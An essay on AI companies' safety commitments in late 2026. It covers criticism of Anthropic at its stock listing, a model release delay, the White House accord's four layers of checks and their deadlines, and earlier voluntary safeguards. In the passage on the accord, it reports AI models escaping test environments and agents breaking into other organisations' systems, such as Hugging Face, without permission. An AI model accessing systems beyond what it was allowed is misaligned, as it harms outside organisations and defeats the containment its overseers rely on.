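Criticism of Anthropic grew much stronger when it went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

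More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. As Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety made three specific charges:

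- Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The number of famous signatories is weak evidence, since most have no inside knowledge of Anthropic. A few, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also have ties to other AI companies. The charge about the pause is true, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair in the case of the February change, because the company announced and explained it publicly.

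The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In March, Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic really thought one company couldn't slow down alone, it should press harder for regulation than it was. The company has since sent American lawmakers a draft law that would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, but supporting one safety law doesn't rule out trying to weaken another.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general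 release of new advanced models.

Anthropic held back a model nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. This supports its view that it can act responsibly without a rigid rule. The delay could also hurt Anthropic commercially, because rivals haven't promised to wait and, on METR's latest trend, the length of task that leading models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and will decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough. The delay also applies only to release, whereas the old promise covered development too.

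### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The White House's December announcement lists xAI as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

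The companies promised four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The original text contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some.

| Layer | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Who decides whether a company's standards are high enough |
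| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 | How much authority the team has |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit has to finish |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The dates improve on the 2023 commitments, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditor is. But as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on time and still have no audit a year later. The deadline for the board committees is even softer, because the companies "will aim to" have them meet, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

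Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. Semafor described the dates as binding, but LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the repercussions, if any, are unknown. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump has also considered a 10-person board to police AI safety.

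The administration may be reluctant to punish its partners. In 2025, AI executives were among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord for the company. He and his wife gave the committee $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donations don't prove that OpenAI will get lenient treatment, and in the summer of 2026 the administration made both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict or delay models. But it did so through improvised orders, which the accord does not replace.

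The accord includes one unusually concrete promise, that the companies will ensure their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the six companies had already reported such incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Outsiders can count these incidents only if companies keep disclosing them.

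The second layer, an internal team to check the controls, addresses a weakness. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A new team will help only if managers have to listen to it. According to Mascellino, the team and the auditors both report to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish what the team or the auditors find.

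Duball also mentions a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI loses, the damages could change its security more than anything in the accord. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

The Cato Institute has been more favourable. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as the start of a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This fits the institute's August analysis, which found few constitutional problems with voluntary bodies but many with compulsory ones. A voluntary accord is quicker than a law, since the six companies set their first deadlines only nine weeks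 after signing. But those deadlines mostly concern setting up teams and hiring, so it will take longer to find out whether models have become safer.

Wang and her colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and open to public verification. The accord is more precise about dates than its predecessor. Its commitments are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI. It is weakest on verification. Wang and her colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done about each part of a commitment six months after making it. Under the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

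A newer British agreement will be even harder to check. In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. The signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They may help establish what the companies and their critics agree on, but fair-minded people could easily disagree about whether a company had kept them.

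### What companies did before any law required it

Companies also developed useful practices while safety commitments were voluntary. Anthropic published its first safety framework two years before California passed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the EU now expect frontier developers to have such frameworks, and their lawmakers could start from documents companies were already using. In this case, companies were faster than governments, as supporters of industry-led monitoring would expect.

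Companies kept some of their promises even though doing so cost money. In May 2025 Anthropic began to apply the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. According to Anthropic, some other companies have introduced similar ones. By the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. By then, six of the eight companies that make audio or image models had joined the steering committee of a group that sets standards for labelling AI-made content.

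Companies could do most of these things alone without losing much ground to rivals. Anthropic describes the cost of its 2025 safeguards as reasonable. The promise Anthropic dropped would have required it to stop advancing while competitors continued, and concern for its reputation wasn't enough to make the company keep it. Outsiders can't see whether companies have kept some promises, such as protecting model weights.

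SB 53 now gives some of these promises legal force, but a developer may rewrite its safety plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with such laws, so California probably couldn't fine it for breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law makes it riskier for a company to break its current plan, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.
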